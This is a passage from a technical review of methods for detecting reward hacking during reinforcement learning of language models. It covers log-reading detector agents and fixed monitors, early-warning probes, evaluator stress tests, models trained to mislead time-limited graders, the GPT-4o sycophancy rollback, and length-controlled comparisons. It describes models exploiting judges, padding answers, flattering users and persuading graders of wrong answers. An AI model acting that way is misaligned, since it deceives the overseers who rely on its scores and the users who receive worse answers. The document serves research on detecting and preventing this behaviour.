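This can be negative only if D is negative and responses that agree on the feature are nearly equal in quality, with a standard deviation below 0.125. Planted biases should therefore do their harm late, after training has removed most of the other differences between responses. Where D is near zero, the feature can spread with almost no loss of quality. The HealthBench models trained with planted wording and warm closings both finished slightly above the starting model's 42.8, so they wouldn't count as reward hacking under the definition of Laidlaw and colleagues.

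### Reading the training log without gold scores

CHERRL also tested whether a detector could date the onset of reward hacking from the training log alone. Its Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA) is a language model that can open any checkpoint's log, count phrases, run Python and keep notes on its hypotheses. It has access to the prompts, checklists, responses and proxy scores, but not the clean scores or the bonus.

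They compared it with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and with two fixed monitors. Each fixed monitor read three responses, with the model's reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps. The table shows the sum of each detector's errors over the six hacked runs.

| Detector | Total distance from onset, in steps | Total distance outside the interval | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
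| RHDA, using Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 11 | 0 |
| RHDA, using Qwen3.5-397B | 167 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, using Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 80 | 0 |
| Claude Code, using three Claude models | 269 to 420 | 86 to 329 | 0 |
| Fixed monitor | 217, over three runs | 172 | 3 |
| Fixed monitor that also saw proxy scores | 300, over three runs | 255 | 3 |

Both fixed monitors missed the bias in all three HealthBench runs. A response that ends with "feel free to ask" looks normal by itself, and only a comparison with earlier checkpoints shows that the model has begun to end every response that way. RHDA usually started by examining widely spaced checkpoints, formed a guess about the feature, and then searched the part of training where that feature became common.

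Comparing only the first and last checkpoints isn't enough. In a development run, an agent that did this recognized the planted wording but dated its onset to step 631, the final checkpoint, instead of step 116.

With the same underlying model, RHDA's 78-step lead over Claude Code comes entirely from the VerInstruct wording run, where RHDA was 16 steps off and Claude Code was 104. Over the other five runs, Claude Code was slightly closer. RHDA also sometimes dated a feature correctly but misidentified it. It dated the HealthBench warm closings to step 75, inside the interval, but described them as padding with commentary, so a team relying on that description would track the wrong feature.

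The researchers scored the detectors only on the six hacked runs, so RHDA's false alarm rate is unknown. They could have included the two runs where the planted feature never spread, or the runs without a planted feature. RHDA also analyzed each log after training had finished, so its errors measure how accurately it dates a past event, not how soon it would have raised an alarm.

A detector without gold scores needs another source of information about quality. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026, *Verifier Errors in RLVR*) study monitors that use only the training record: prompts, responses, the scorer's verdicts and anything computed from them. This record looks the same whether the responses the scorer accepted are right or wrong. They prove that without further assumptions about correctness, such a monitor raises the alarm just as often when nothing is wrong as when the model is exploiting the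 scorer.

RHDA gets around this result by applying its own standard for a good answer, which makes it an informal gold judge that nobody has validated. It is best used to suggest features. A team can then collect gold labels to check whether those features still predict quality.

Two other studies show why false alarms need their own test. Hahm and colleagues looked for prompts whose responses split into a high-reward and a low-reward cluster, and their method had a false positive rate of 56%. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* compared models that exploited a word-game score with a harmlessly changed model, matched on a measure of how much it had changed. None of six log-based diagnostics passed a predetermined test of whether they responded specifically to the exploitation. This evidence is weak because it comes from a tiny model and one random seed, and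 the exploiting models learned by imitation after seven attempts with reinforcement learning had failed. Comparing against a harmlessly changed model is still a good idea, and CHERRL doesn't do it.

### Signals that come before the behaviour

Counting how often a feature appears cannot reveal anything until the model produces it. Some researchers have looked for earlier signs, mostly in coding tasks with known exploits.

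In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model against tests with three known loopholes. At each checkpoint, they showed the model a fixed set of programs that passed the faulty tests but failed the full tests. They asked it whether each program solved the task, whether the faulty tests would accept the program, and how the program got past them. Two AI judges graded the replies. The probe score, the share of programs for which the model did well on all three questions, rose above 0.35 near step 124. Sustained hacking (at least 25% of outputs) began near step 164. Checkpoints with under 5% hacking but a high probe score reached a hacking rate of 37% within 20 steps.

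The 40-step lead depends on a threshold that the researchers chose after seeing the curves, though they report the same order for nearby values. The probe needs gold labels only once, to build the fixed set. However, it measures the model's ability rather than its current behavior. When the researchers switched the reward to the full tests, hacking fell from 40% to 3% while the probe score barely moved. After they restored the faulty tests, hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps, so the high score had still been informative. The same idea could be used to track length or headings, by asking each checkpoint which of two equally good answers the judge would prefer, but the coding result doesn't show that this would work.

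EleutherAI tried to estimate the probability of an exploit before it was common enough to count. It started the model's reasoning with a few words that lead towards an exploit, measured how often the model followed through, and corrected for how unlikely the model was to begin that way by itself. The early estimates were too low by two to five orders of magnitude, but their trend over the first few checkpoints perfectly separated the six cases in which an exploit type later passed 10% from the ten in which it didn't. Most of the ten came from models that hadn't been trained on exploits, which made the task easy, and the experiment used fine-tuning on examples instead of reinforcement learning. For feature tracking, the result suggests that the trend of a measure can still be informative when the measure is poorly calibrated.

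A third approach doesn't need a named exploit. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained one model to exploit a reward model and a small classifier to recognize the exploits from the reward model's internal activations. They then reduced the reward of responses that the classifier scored as likely exploits. With Llama-3.1-8B, this cut average length from 341 tokens under ordinary training to 157, while a measure of overlap with reference summaries rose slightly, from 24.1 to 25.0. A team could plot the classifier's average score at each checkpoint beside length, and if both rose, that would be a reason to collect gold labels. The results show that the method can restrain length, but they don't show that the classifier's score would give early warning.

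### From one planted feature to several natural ones

CHERRL comes close to the direct test of decoupling that the earlier experiments lacked, but its planted features were almost unrelated to quality from the start, with a highest early odds ratio of 1.09. In an ordinary run, by contrast, longer answers are often better at first. The paper also reports odds ratios only for the first 30 and 60 steps, so it can't show how the association changed around the onset. The same design could test decoupling if the experimenters planted a bonus for a feature that improves responses up to a point and computed the conditional correlation at every checkpoint.

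The planted bonus is also unusually easy to measure. A response either gets it or doesn't, and its size never varies, so the experimenters can subtract it exactly. Real judges may increase the reward gradually with length, and may mix length with coverage, headings and a confident tone. In that case there is no fixed bonus b to subtract, and G(t) has to come from a separate gold measure, which has its own errors.

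Subtracting the clean score also hides any bias in the clean judge. A preference for long answers, for example, would enter both scores and cancel out of G. Two of the paper's authors graded a sample of responses from 24 steps, and their scores differed from the clean judge's by 0.095 on average, but that average doesn't show whether the errors grow with length. In the HealthBench self-praise run, one version of Claude Code blamed growing length and dated the onset to step 158, which counted as an error of 302 steps. This may have been a false alarm, or the model being trained may have been exploiting an unplanted preference for length.

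When several features are exploitable, the model may switch from one to another during training. In three of the six runs where Lyu and colleagues had fine-tuned the model to produce two patterns, the second pattern began to spread 10 to 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by step 300. In two other runs, blocking the dominant pattern delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps, after which the model used a different one. A monitor that tracked only the first feature would have shown it disappearing while the model continued to fool the judge.

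## Training runs judged by people

In ordinary runs on open-ended tasks such as summarizing, the gold score usually has to come from people. Their ratings are expensive and noisy, and may share the proxy's weaknesses.

### Summaries at increasing levels of optimization

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to summarize Reddit posts. They trained a reward model on paid labelers' choices between pairs of summaries. To find out how far they could optimize against the reward model, they used reinforcement learning to train several models with different KL penalties. Labelers then compared each model's summaries with the ones the posters had written.

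Light optimization against the reward model improved the summaries. With further optimization, human preference fell short of the reward model's predictions, and eventually higher predicted scores went with worse summaries. A model at a KL of about 250 wrote long, poor summaries with many oddities, though they still gave the gist of the post. Each measurement came from a separately trained model, so the experiment shows that quality peaks but not when it peaks within a run.

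The same paper reports how well several measures predicted people's choices before and after training. In each comparison, the labeler chose between two summaries of the same post, both written by the same 6.7-billion-parameter model. The table shows how often each measure matched the labeler's choice, with standard errors.

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Another labeler's choice | 70.8% ± 2.6 | 60.4% ± 5.9 |
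| Reward model's choice | 69.7% ± 1.1 | 62.3% ± 2.1 |
| The longer summary | 56.9% ± 0.6 | 55.8% ± 2.2 |
| More overlap with the human-written summary | 56.9% ± 0.6 | 49.9% ± 2.1 |

Length predicted people's choices about equally well before and after training. ROUGE, a standard automatic measure of overlap with the human-written summary, stopped predicting them altogether, even though nobody had trained the model to raise it.

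The reward model seems to have become less accurate, but the labelers also agreed less with one another. Suppose each labeler picks the truly better summary with the same probability, independently of the others. If two labelers agree with probability a, and the reward model agrees with a labeler with probability m, then the probability s that the reward model is right satisfies

2m − 1 = (2s − 1) · √(2a − 1)

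The table's figures give s = 81% before training and 77% after, so about half of the apparent decline disappears. The remaining half is also doubtful, because moving the labelers' later agreement rate up or down by one standard error changes the 77% to 72% or 91%.

Stiennon and colleagues also had people rate summaries of news articles on a seven-point scale. At the same model size, each extra 100 characters was associated with a rating 0.38 points higher before reinforcement learning and 0.87 points higher after it. Average length rose from 127 to 175 characters, while its standard deviation barely changed. So summaries grew longer while length became a better sign of quality, probably because even 175 characters left out much of a news article. The paper gives no uncertainty for these slopes and describes no adjustment for differences between articles. Still, they are a reason not to treat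 growth in length as evidence of decoupling.

### The Evaluator Stress Test

*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) covered 32 conditions, combining four tasks (summarization, instruction following, safe refusal, and long answers with citations), two sizes of Llama 3, two training methods and two AI judges. The researchers sampled responses at 10 checkpoints per condition. Three people annotated 1,200 response pairs in all and classed about 17% as gaming, meaning that the response exploited the judge without being better.

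One detector tracks the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores. It raises an alarm when the drop in correlation exceeds the mean drop seen during a calibration period by more than two standard deviations. The main results come from summarization:

| Judge | Correlation at checkpoint 1 | At checkpoint 10 | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.61 | Checkpoint 4 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.79 | 0.58 | Checkpoint 3 |

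These models learned through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preferred and rejected answers without a reinforcement-learning loop. Across all conditions, the alarm came a median of three checkpoints before people began to prefer the model's answers less than half the time.

The second detector, which gives the study its name, needs no human scores once the team has set its threshold. It rewrites a response y in two ways and asks the judge to score the new versions:

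1. Five *format perturbations* change the layout, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headings. They keep the meaning, and keep the length within 5%.
2. Five *content perturbations* paraphrase the response or extract its key information while keeping the layout.

Let Δ_fmt be the original score minus the average score of the reformatted versions, and Δ_cnt the original score minus the average score of the content versions. The detector computes

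G(y) = Δ_fmt / (Δ_fmt + Δ_cnt + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. It flags the response as gaming if G exceeds 0.6. In the paper's example of a good summary, Δ_fmt is 0.08 and Δ_cnt is 0.15, so G is about 0.35. A repetitive summary full of headings has a Δ_fmt of 0.31 and a Δ_cnt of −0.12, so G is about 1.6.

A third detector looks for correct answers that rest on invalid reasoning, and a vote combines all three. Over all conditions, 72% of the responses that the combination flagged were gaming, and it caught 75% of the gaming responses. (The abstract's higher figures, 74% and 79%, match those for a single condition.)

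### What the rewritten answers measure

Akter and colleagues state that G lies between 0 and 1, but it can fall outside that range because either difference can be negative. G is 1.6 in their example. If the repetitive summary's Δ_cnt were −0.40 instead of −0.12, G would be about −3.4 and the detector would not flag the summary, even though its headings added just as much reward.

The content perturbations also change the content very little, because a rewritten answer must closely match the original in meaning to pass an automatic audit. In *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a set of tests for AI judges, a sound judge should not change its score when an answer is paraphrased or laid out differently. With such a judge, both differences are close to zero and G is mostly noise.

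Padding can even lower G. Extracting the key information from a padded answer makes it shorter, so a judge that favors longer answers will score it lower. The lower score raises Δ_cnt, and the detector attributes the lost points to content. The format perturbations can't correct for this, because they hold length nearly constant.

The paper guarantees mathematically that a response with G above a threshold τ has a proxy score above its true quality. The guaranteed gap is τ/(1 − τ) times Δ_cnt, minus an allowance of up to 0.15 for imperfect rewriting. At τ = 0.6, with the full allowance, the gap is 1.5 · Δ_cnt − 0.15. For the repetitive summary this is −0.33, so the proxy score is not guaranteed to exceed true quality. The guarantee is strongest when the judge responds to content and disappears when format explains the whole score, which is the case the detector is meant to catch.

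A better way to test whether a reward model responds to content is to change the facts. Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of the people in summaries, and their two reward models scored the correct version higher 93% and 97% of the time. They also asked labelers to improve summaries with small edits. When an edit made the summary shorter, other people preferred the improved version 76% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time. This second test compares the reward model's preference for length with people's, and a team could repeat it on responses from each checkpoint.

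### Two detectors with different blind spots

Akter and colleagues also constructed 150 examples of each of three kinds of gaming that don't depend on format. The table shows the percentage of gaming responses that each method caught.

| Type of gaming | Perturbations | Correlation tracking | All detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent on format | 76.4 | 48.2 | 79.1 |
| Confident false statements | 14.2 | 69.8 | 72.3 |
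| Agreeing with a mistaken user | 11.7 | 67.1 | 70.8 |
| Invented citations | 18.3 | 71.4 | 74.6 |

Reformatting an answer doesn't reveal an invented citation, because the citation is false in any format. People who check the citation will rate the answer lower than the judge does, so their scores can reveal the problem. Correlation tracking would still miss it if every answer contained an invented citation that lowered quality by the same amount, as in the earlier example of self-praise.

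The percentages for correlation tracking are hard to interpret. A correlation describes a batch of responses, and the paper doesn't explain how a drop in correlation identifies a particular response as gaming. The broad pattern is still plausible because the differences are large and there is a clear reason for what each method misses.

The study also includes a control that CHERRL lacked, a set of responses that had improved legitimately. The false positive rate on these was 3.2% per response, which doesn't show how often the system would raise a false alarm during a whole run.

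### Whether the warning came early

The claim of a three-checkpoint lead has much weaker support. If the 1,200 pairs were spread evenly, there would be fewer than four per condition at each checkpoint. Even if the researchers pooled both model sizes, each point on the summarization curves would be based on seven or eight pairs, too few to show when a drop of 0.15 occurred. They may have collected other human scores, since their protocol calls for 100 samples during calibration, but the paper doesn't say how many responses went into each correlation.

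The alarms also conflict with the protocol, which reserves checkpoints 1 to 5 for calibration and allows no alarms until checkpoint 6. The alarms at checkpoints 3 and 4 must therefore have come from another procedure, perhaps one applied after the run. If the correlation was already falling during calibration, the decline would also have distorted the baseline. Even with a stable correlation, five calibration values give only a rough threshold. For a stable, normally distributed series, the chance of exceeding the mean by two standard deviations is 2.3% at each check if the mean and standard deviation are known exactly, and about 7% if they are estimated from five values.

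The protocol specifies a sliding window of 50 checkpoints, but the runs have only 10. The window may be left over from the paper's experiments in games and simulators, where the detector used 50 time steps. The protocol also makes human labels optional after calibration, although computing a correlation between judge and human scores requires them.

The end point of the lead is also uncertain. The researchers measure the lead from the alarm to the checkpoint where the human win rate falls below 50%, which may come well after quality starts to fall. In a later experiment, their model trained without intervention has a win rate of 52.1% and a judge–human correlation of 0.61, which matches the correlation at checkpoint 10 with the GPT-4 judge. If these figures describe the same run, its win rate never fell below 50%.

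The study doesn't compare the correlation alarm with an alarm based on the win rate itself. A fair test would also include this comparison, since both alarms can be computed from the same human labels.

The overall fall in correlation is more credible than its timing. It was large and similar for both judges, and the researchers saw matching changes in the answers, including a 40% increase in length without added information. The paper doesn't rule out that part of the fall came from answers becoming more alike. The result supports repeatedly checking a judge against people, but it doesn't show that correlation gives earlier warning than average quality.

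Acting on the detectors may also have helped. When they flagged more than 10% of a batch, the training program penalized the format, varied the judge or removed the flagged responses. The final win rate was 60.4%, compared with 52.1% without intervention and 54.2% with extra computation alone. It is unclear which intervention was responsible, because one table lists 60.4% for the format penalty alone, while another lists only 57.6% for the penalty plus filtering.

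### When training misleads the graders

So far, human ratings have served as the gold score. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether human ratings are reliable enough to serve as one, using tasks with known answers. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Graders had three minutes to judge an answer, with the story available, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run. They didn't know whether a response came from the model before or after reinforcement learning.

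The researchers trained question-answering models against two reward models, one built for the task and one built from general chat preferences. They rewarded the programming models for passing the two easiest unit tests (small automatic checks of a program's output).

| Setting | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong responses approved, before and after | Graders' error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
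| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward, graders were less accurate than chance. They tried at least as hard with the trained model as with the original. They used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer testing the trained model's programs.

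A monitor based on these approvals would have shown proxy and gold scores rising together. A correlation check would also have shown no problem. In programming, the proxy's correlation with the graders' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the graders' correlation with each other (0.63), partly because the proxy imitated their habit of running a few simple tests. The correlation between the graders' verdicts and actual correctness was only 0.49.

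In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems with the training. The program had cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward models were not given the stories, so they could reward a persuasive argument but could not check it. In reruns of the original set-up, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

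They then repeated the general-reward experiment with full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. When they went back to incomplete stories but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as reward rose. They didn't repeat the human study or the other two settings. Wen and colleagues defend the set-up as realistic in a reply published with *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a forum version of the critique. They argue that smaller companies also cut long inputs and that human judges rarely have time to check long documents.

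The critique greatly weakens the claim that ordinary training makes models misleading, because a model that can't find the answer, trained by a scorer that can't check it, has little to learn except persuasion. But the graders did have the full passage and still made mistakes. The study therefore shows that approval from time-limited graders can rise without any gain in correctness, though it doesn't show how often this happens in a well-designed run.

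### Good ratings before a bad release

A related problem appeared on April 25, 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

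OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the release evaluations specifically measured sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the model because of the positive results.

The user comparison was a poor gold measure for this failure because, like the new reward, it depended largely on whether users liked the answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised more testing by users before release, which might have produced more approval of the same kind. In its later account, the company also committed to measuring sycophancy directly and letting experts' concerns block a launch, which would address the problem better. OpenAI published no scores from successive checkpoints, so readers can't tell from its account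 whether the change was detectable earlier in training.

### Measuring the graders' errors

Several inexpensive measures can make human labels more trustworthy. Stiennon and colleagues raised labelers' agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77% by taking the most common choice of three labelers. Because labelers' standards might drift, they also included comparisons between the starting model's summaries and human-written ones in most batches. The labelers' preference between the two stayed roughly constant. This check would reveal labelers becoming stricter, but it can't reveal a new style of answer that fools them, because the starting model doesn't write in that style.

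Detecting that problem requires fresh responses to some questions with known answers. Suppose a share c of responses is correct, and graders approve a fraction s of the correct ones and f of the wrong ones. The overall approval rate is

A = s·c + f·(1 − c)

and solving for the share that is correct gives

c = (A − f) / (s − f)

For example, suppose half the responses are correct throughout training, and graders always approve 80% of those. If they approve 41% of wrong responses at first and 65% later, as in one of Wen and colleagues' settings, overall approval rises from 60.5% to 72.5%. A team that still used 41% to estimate accuracy from overall approval would calculate that 81% of the later responses were correct. Using 65% would give the right figure, 50%.

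The team therefore has to remeasure s and f on responses from the current checkpoint as the model changes. To monitor length, it should also measure them separately for long and short answers, in case the graders, like the proxy, favor length.

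## Comparing responses matched on the feature

Even with reliable graders, a win over the starting model doesn't show whether the later model writes better answers or only longer ones. Comparing pairs of responses to the same prompt can show which, and there are two ways to choose the pairs.

An *across-checkpoint* comparison pairs an early response with a late one of nearly equal length, which shows whether quality has improved apart from length. A *within-checkpoint* comparison pairs a long response with a short one from the same checkpoint. It shows how extra length affects quality at that stage of training, so it is the only one of the two that tests directly for decoupling.

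### Building the pairs

For an across-checkpoint comparison:

1. Sample several responses to each prompt from the starting model and from the current checkpoint.
2. Fix a matching tolerance before any grading, for example a length difference of at most 10%.
3. For each prompt, pick at random one early–late pair within the tolerance. Skip prompts that have none, and record how many there were.
4. Hide which checkpoint wrote which response, put the two in random order, and ask a grader which is better. A tie counts as half a win.
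5. Compute the late model's win rate w over the n pairs, with the 95% interval w ± 1.96 · √(w(1 − w)/n).

A within-checkpoint comparison pairs two responses from the same checkpoint, one longer than the other by a set amount, say 80 to 120 words. The win rate is the share of pairs that the longer response wins. The set amount has to stay the same throughout the run. If the team took the longest and shortest responses each time, the win rate would drift towards 50% as responses became closer in length, even if an extra hundred words still helped just as much.

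Random order matters most with AI judges. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) showed judges each pair of summaries twice, swapping the order. The smallest judge chose the same position both times for 56% of pairs, and the largest did so for 18%. The researchers therefore averaged the two verdicts. The formula for the interval holds when each prompt has one pair, but if prompts have several, the team should compute the interval by resampling whole prompts.

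In the invented run below, answers average 200 words at the start and 320 at step 400.

| Comparison | Pairs | Wins | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 400 against start, any length | 200 | 130 for step 400 | 65% | 58% to 72% |
| Step 400 against start, equal length | 120 | 62 for step 400 | 52% | 43% to 61% |
| Longer against shorter, at the start | 200 | 126 for the longer | 63% | 56% to 70% |
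| Longer against shorter, at step 400 | 200 | 98 for the longer | 49% | 42% to 56% |

At equal length, the later model is not clearly better, so much of its 65% win rate probably comes from writing more. That was a real gain, because an extra hundred words improved the starting model's chances of winning. By step 400, another hundred words no longer helps. The longer response's win rate has fallen from 63% to 49%, a drop of 14 points with an interval of roughly 4 to 24, so length probably no longer predicts quality and the team should stop rewarding it.

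The equal-length result alone doesn't show whether the extra words help. A model could win 60% of equal-length pairs because its facts had become more accurate, even if its extra words had stopped helping. The team should also compute the any-length win rate on just the 120 prompts that had a match, because the other 80 may differ.

### The reward gained within length bins

The best-known comparison of responses matched on length used reward instead of gold scores. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three datasets: WebGPT (general questions), Stack (technical questions) and RLCD (dialogue). They sorted responses from before and after training into bins 20 tokens wide and measured how much the average reward increased within each bin. The *non-length reward gain* is the average of these increases, weighted by the number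 of responses in each bin.

For example, suppose 80 of 100 responses are short and earn a reward of 1.0 each, and 20 are long and earn 2.0 each. After training, 20 are short and earn 1.1 each, and 80 are long and earn 2.1 each. Mean reward has risen by 0.7, from 1.2 to 1.9, but only by 0.1 within each length bin. The other 0.6 comes from the shift towards long responses.

| Dataset | Mean length before and after, in tokens | Total reward gain | Gain within bins | Share within bins |
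|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100, 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2.0% |
| Stack | 203, 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53.4% |
| RLCD | 59, 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27.2% |

The 2% figure is less reliable than it looks because few WebGPT responses from before and after training fell in the same bins, so the within-bin gain was estimated from a small and unusual part of the data. In a run with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the mean length to 120 tokens, the within-bin share was 15.1%. On Stack, responses were already close to the length limit, so the model had less to gain from writing more.

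These gains are all in proxy reward, so they show how the model earned its score but not whether the longer answers were better. Applying the same calculation to gold scores would show that.

Singhal and colleagues also trained models on length alone. A response of a given length earned

reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|

where L was a target of 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Simulated annotators, built from OpenAI models, then compared each trained model with the supervised model it started from. The table shows how often the trained model, or a simpler alternative, won.

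| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of eight supervised responses | 48% | 57% | 52% |

With 500 prompts per dataset, each figure is uncertain by about 4 points, so the experiment can't distinguish the two kinds of PPO. It detected no advantage from using the learned reward model instead of a token count.

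The annotators were not necessarily judging by length alone. On WebGPT, the model rewarded only for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while the longest of eight supervised responses averaged 141 tokens and won 48%. Training on length must have changed something else about the responses. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the model reached the target length by writing more descriptively. Without the penalty, the length-only model's win rate on RLCD fell to 51%.

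Later studies found larger gains at equal length. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) compared answers from Tülu 2 models, before and after DPO, with GPT-4's answers. One version of the test used a single GPT-4 answer to each question. The other, AdapAlpaca, used five, each in a different 200-word length range, and the judge compared the model's answer with the GPT-4 answer in the same range.

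| Model size | Gain from DPO, fixed reference | Gain from DPO, length-matched reference |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 4.73 points | 3.20 points |
| 13 billion | 6.47 points | 5.10 points |
| 70 billion | 8.33 points | 6.96 points |

After matching on length, between 68% and 84% of the gain in win rate remains, measured in percentage points. These figures overstate how much remains, because all the win rates are below 18%, and a one-point difference is a larger change in odds the closer the rate is to zero. Measured in log-odds, ln(w/(1 − w)), between 53% and 67% of the gain remains. The length ranges are also wide enough to leave some length advantage in place, since a 390-word answer can be compared with a 210-word one.

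The share due to length therefore varies with the data and the reward model. The WebGPT reward model was weak, agreeing with human choices 61.5% of the time, compared with 55.7% for always choosing the longer answer. Its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length among responses to the same prompt, so a policy trained against it had little to learn besides writing longer answers.

### Predicting the win rate at equal length

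Matching discards every pair outside the tolerance. Regression keeps them all, by estimating how the chance of winning depends on relative length and then reading off the value at equal length. Lee and colleagues fitted the logistic curve

log-odds that A wins = a + b · (length of A / length of B)

to human choices, then set the ratio to 1. They had trained models on human feedback (RLHF) and on AI feedback (RLAIF), and compared both with a supervised model.

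| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, equal length | Dialogue | Dialogue, equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF against supervised | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| RLAIF against supervised | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |

RLHF summaries averaged 161 characters and supervised ones 132, a ratio of 1.22. If every pair had that ratio, the fall from 73% to 61% would imply a b of about 2.5, and a summary only 10% longer than the other would win about 67% of the time. Length was associated with roughly half of RLHF's advantage in summarization but only a small part of its advantage in dialogue. On another dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither kind of training showed a meaningful gain once the researchers corrected for length.

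These results rest on human judgements, unlike those of Singhal and colleagues, and they make it hard to argue that reinforcement learning only lengthens answers. However, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, they depend on the curve having the right shape. Swapping A and B can also change the result, because the length ratio is not symmetric around 1, its value when the answers are equally long. The ratio is 2 when A is twice as long as B, but 0.5 when A is half as long. Using the logarithm of the ratio avoids this, because those two cases are then equally far from zero, the value for equal lengths.

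With the logarithm, a single regression of the current checkpoint against the starting model estimates both the current model's advantage at equal length (the constant a) and the value of relative length (the slope b). A team could plot both over the training run. The slope is only an approximate test of decoupling, because it mixes the value of length in the starting model's answers with its value in the current model's. Comparing responses from the same checkpoint avoids this problem.

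### Length control on public leaderboards

The most widely used adjustments of this kind come from leaderboards. AlpacaEval has a language model compare a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of a reference model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted the judge's choices with

log-odds of winning = (model term) + φ · tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + (instruction term)

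The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. The tanh function flattens out, so a very large difference in length counts for little more than a large one. The *length-controlled win rate* is the average prediction over all instructions with the length term set to zero.

They tested the adjustment by telling GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. Its ordinary win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while the length-controlled rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. The adjustment also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on pairs of anonymous answers, from 0.94 to 0.98. With 38 models compared, that improvement has a p-value of 0.07, so it is suggestive rather than firm. Researchers still use the measure; for example, *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal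 Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) reports length-controlled win rates next to ordinary ones.

*Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, LMSYS, 2024) describes Chatbot Arena's own adjustment, *style control*, introduced in August 2024. Style control adds differences in length, headers, bold text and lists to the regression that produces the rankings. Each difference is divided by the sum of the two responses' values, because 20 extra tokens matter much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. For the same reason, it is better to set the matching tolerance as a percentage. With style control, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

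The site, now called Arena, has continued to add terms. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, on May 12, 2026 it began correcting votes from one type of comparison for advantages to the answer on the left and to models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns. Arena was also still maintaining style control. After a user reported in *Text style control is out of sync* that Gemini 3.5 Flash, added on May 19, was missing from the public style-control data, a maintainer added it. Other leaderboards have adopted the approach. For example, Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes controls for length, formatting and loading time.

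A leaderboard estimates the length coefficient so that it can remove the effect of length from its scores. A team checking whether length still predicts quality would instead plot the coefficient at each checkpoint. It would also need its own gold labels, since AlpacaEval's φ measures only how length relates to the judge's preferences.

### Rewriting one response

Natural pairs always differ in several ways. A long answer may beat a short one because it contains an extra fact, and no choice of matching tolerance will remove that difference. An *edited pair* avoids this problem by pairing a response with a rewrite of it, usually by another language model, that is shorter or longer but has the same content. Graders then compare the two versions.

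Kim and colleagues used such pairs to diagnose and retrain reward models. They started with 50,000 comparisons in which the preferred response was the longer one, and used GPT-4o-mini to produce about 474,000 rewrites that changed the length but kept the meaning. They then scored each pair again with one response replaced by its rewrite. In 47.4% of pairs, more than half of the rewrites reversed the reward model's ranking.

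That figure is not the share of all choices that length decides, because the sample contained only cases where the longer response had won. Some reversals may also have nothing to do with length, since any rewording can reverse the order of two responses that score almost the same. Rewriting responses without changing their length would show how often this happens.

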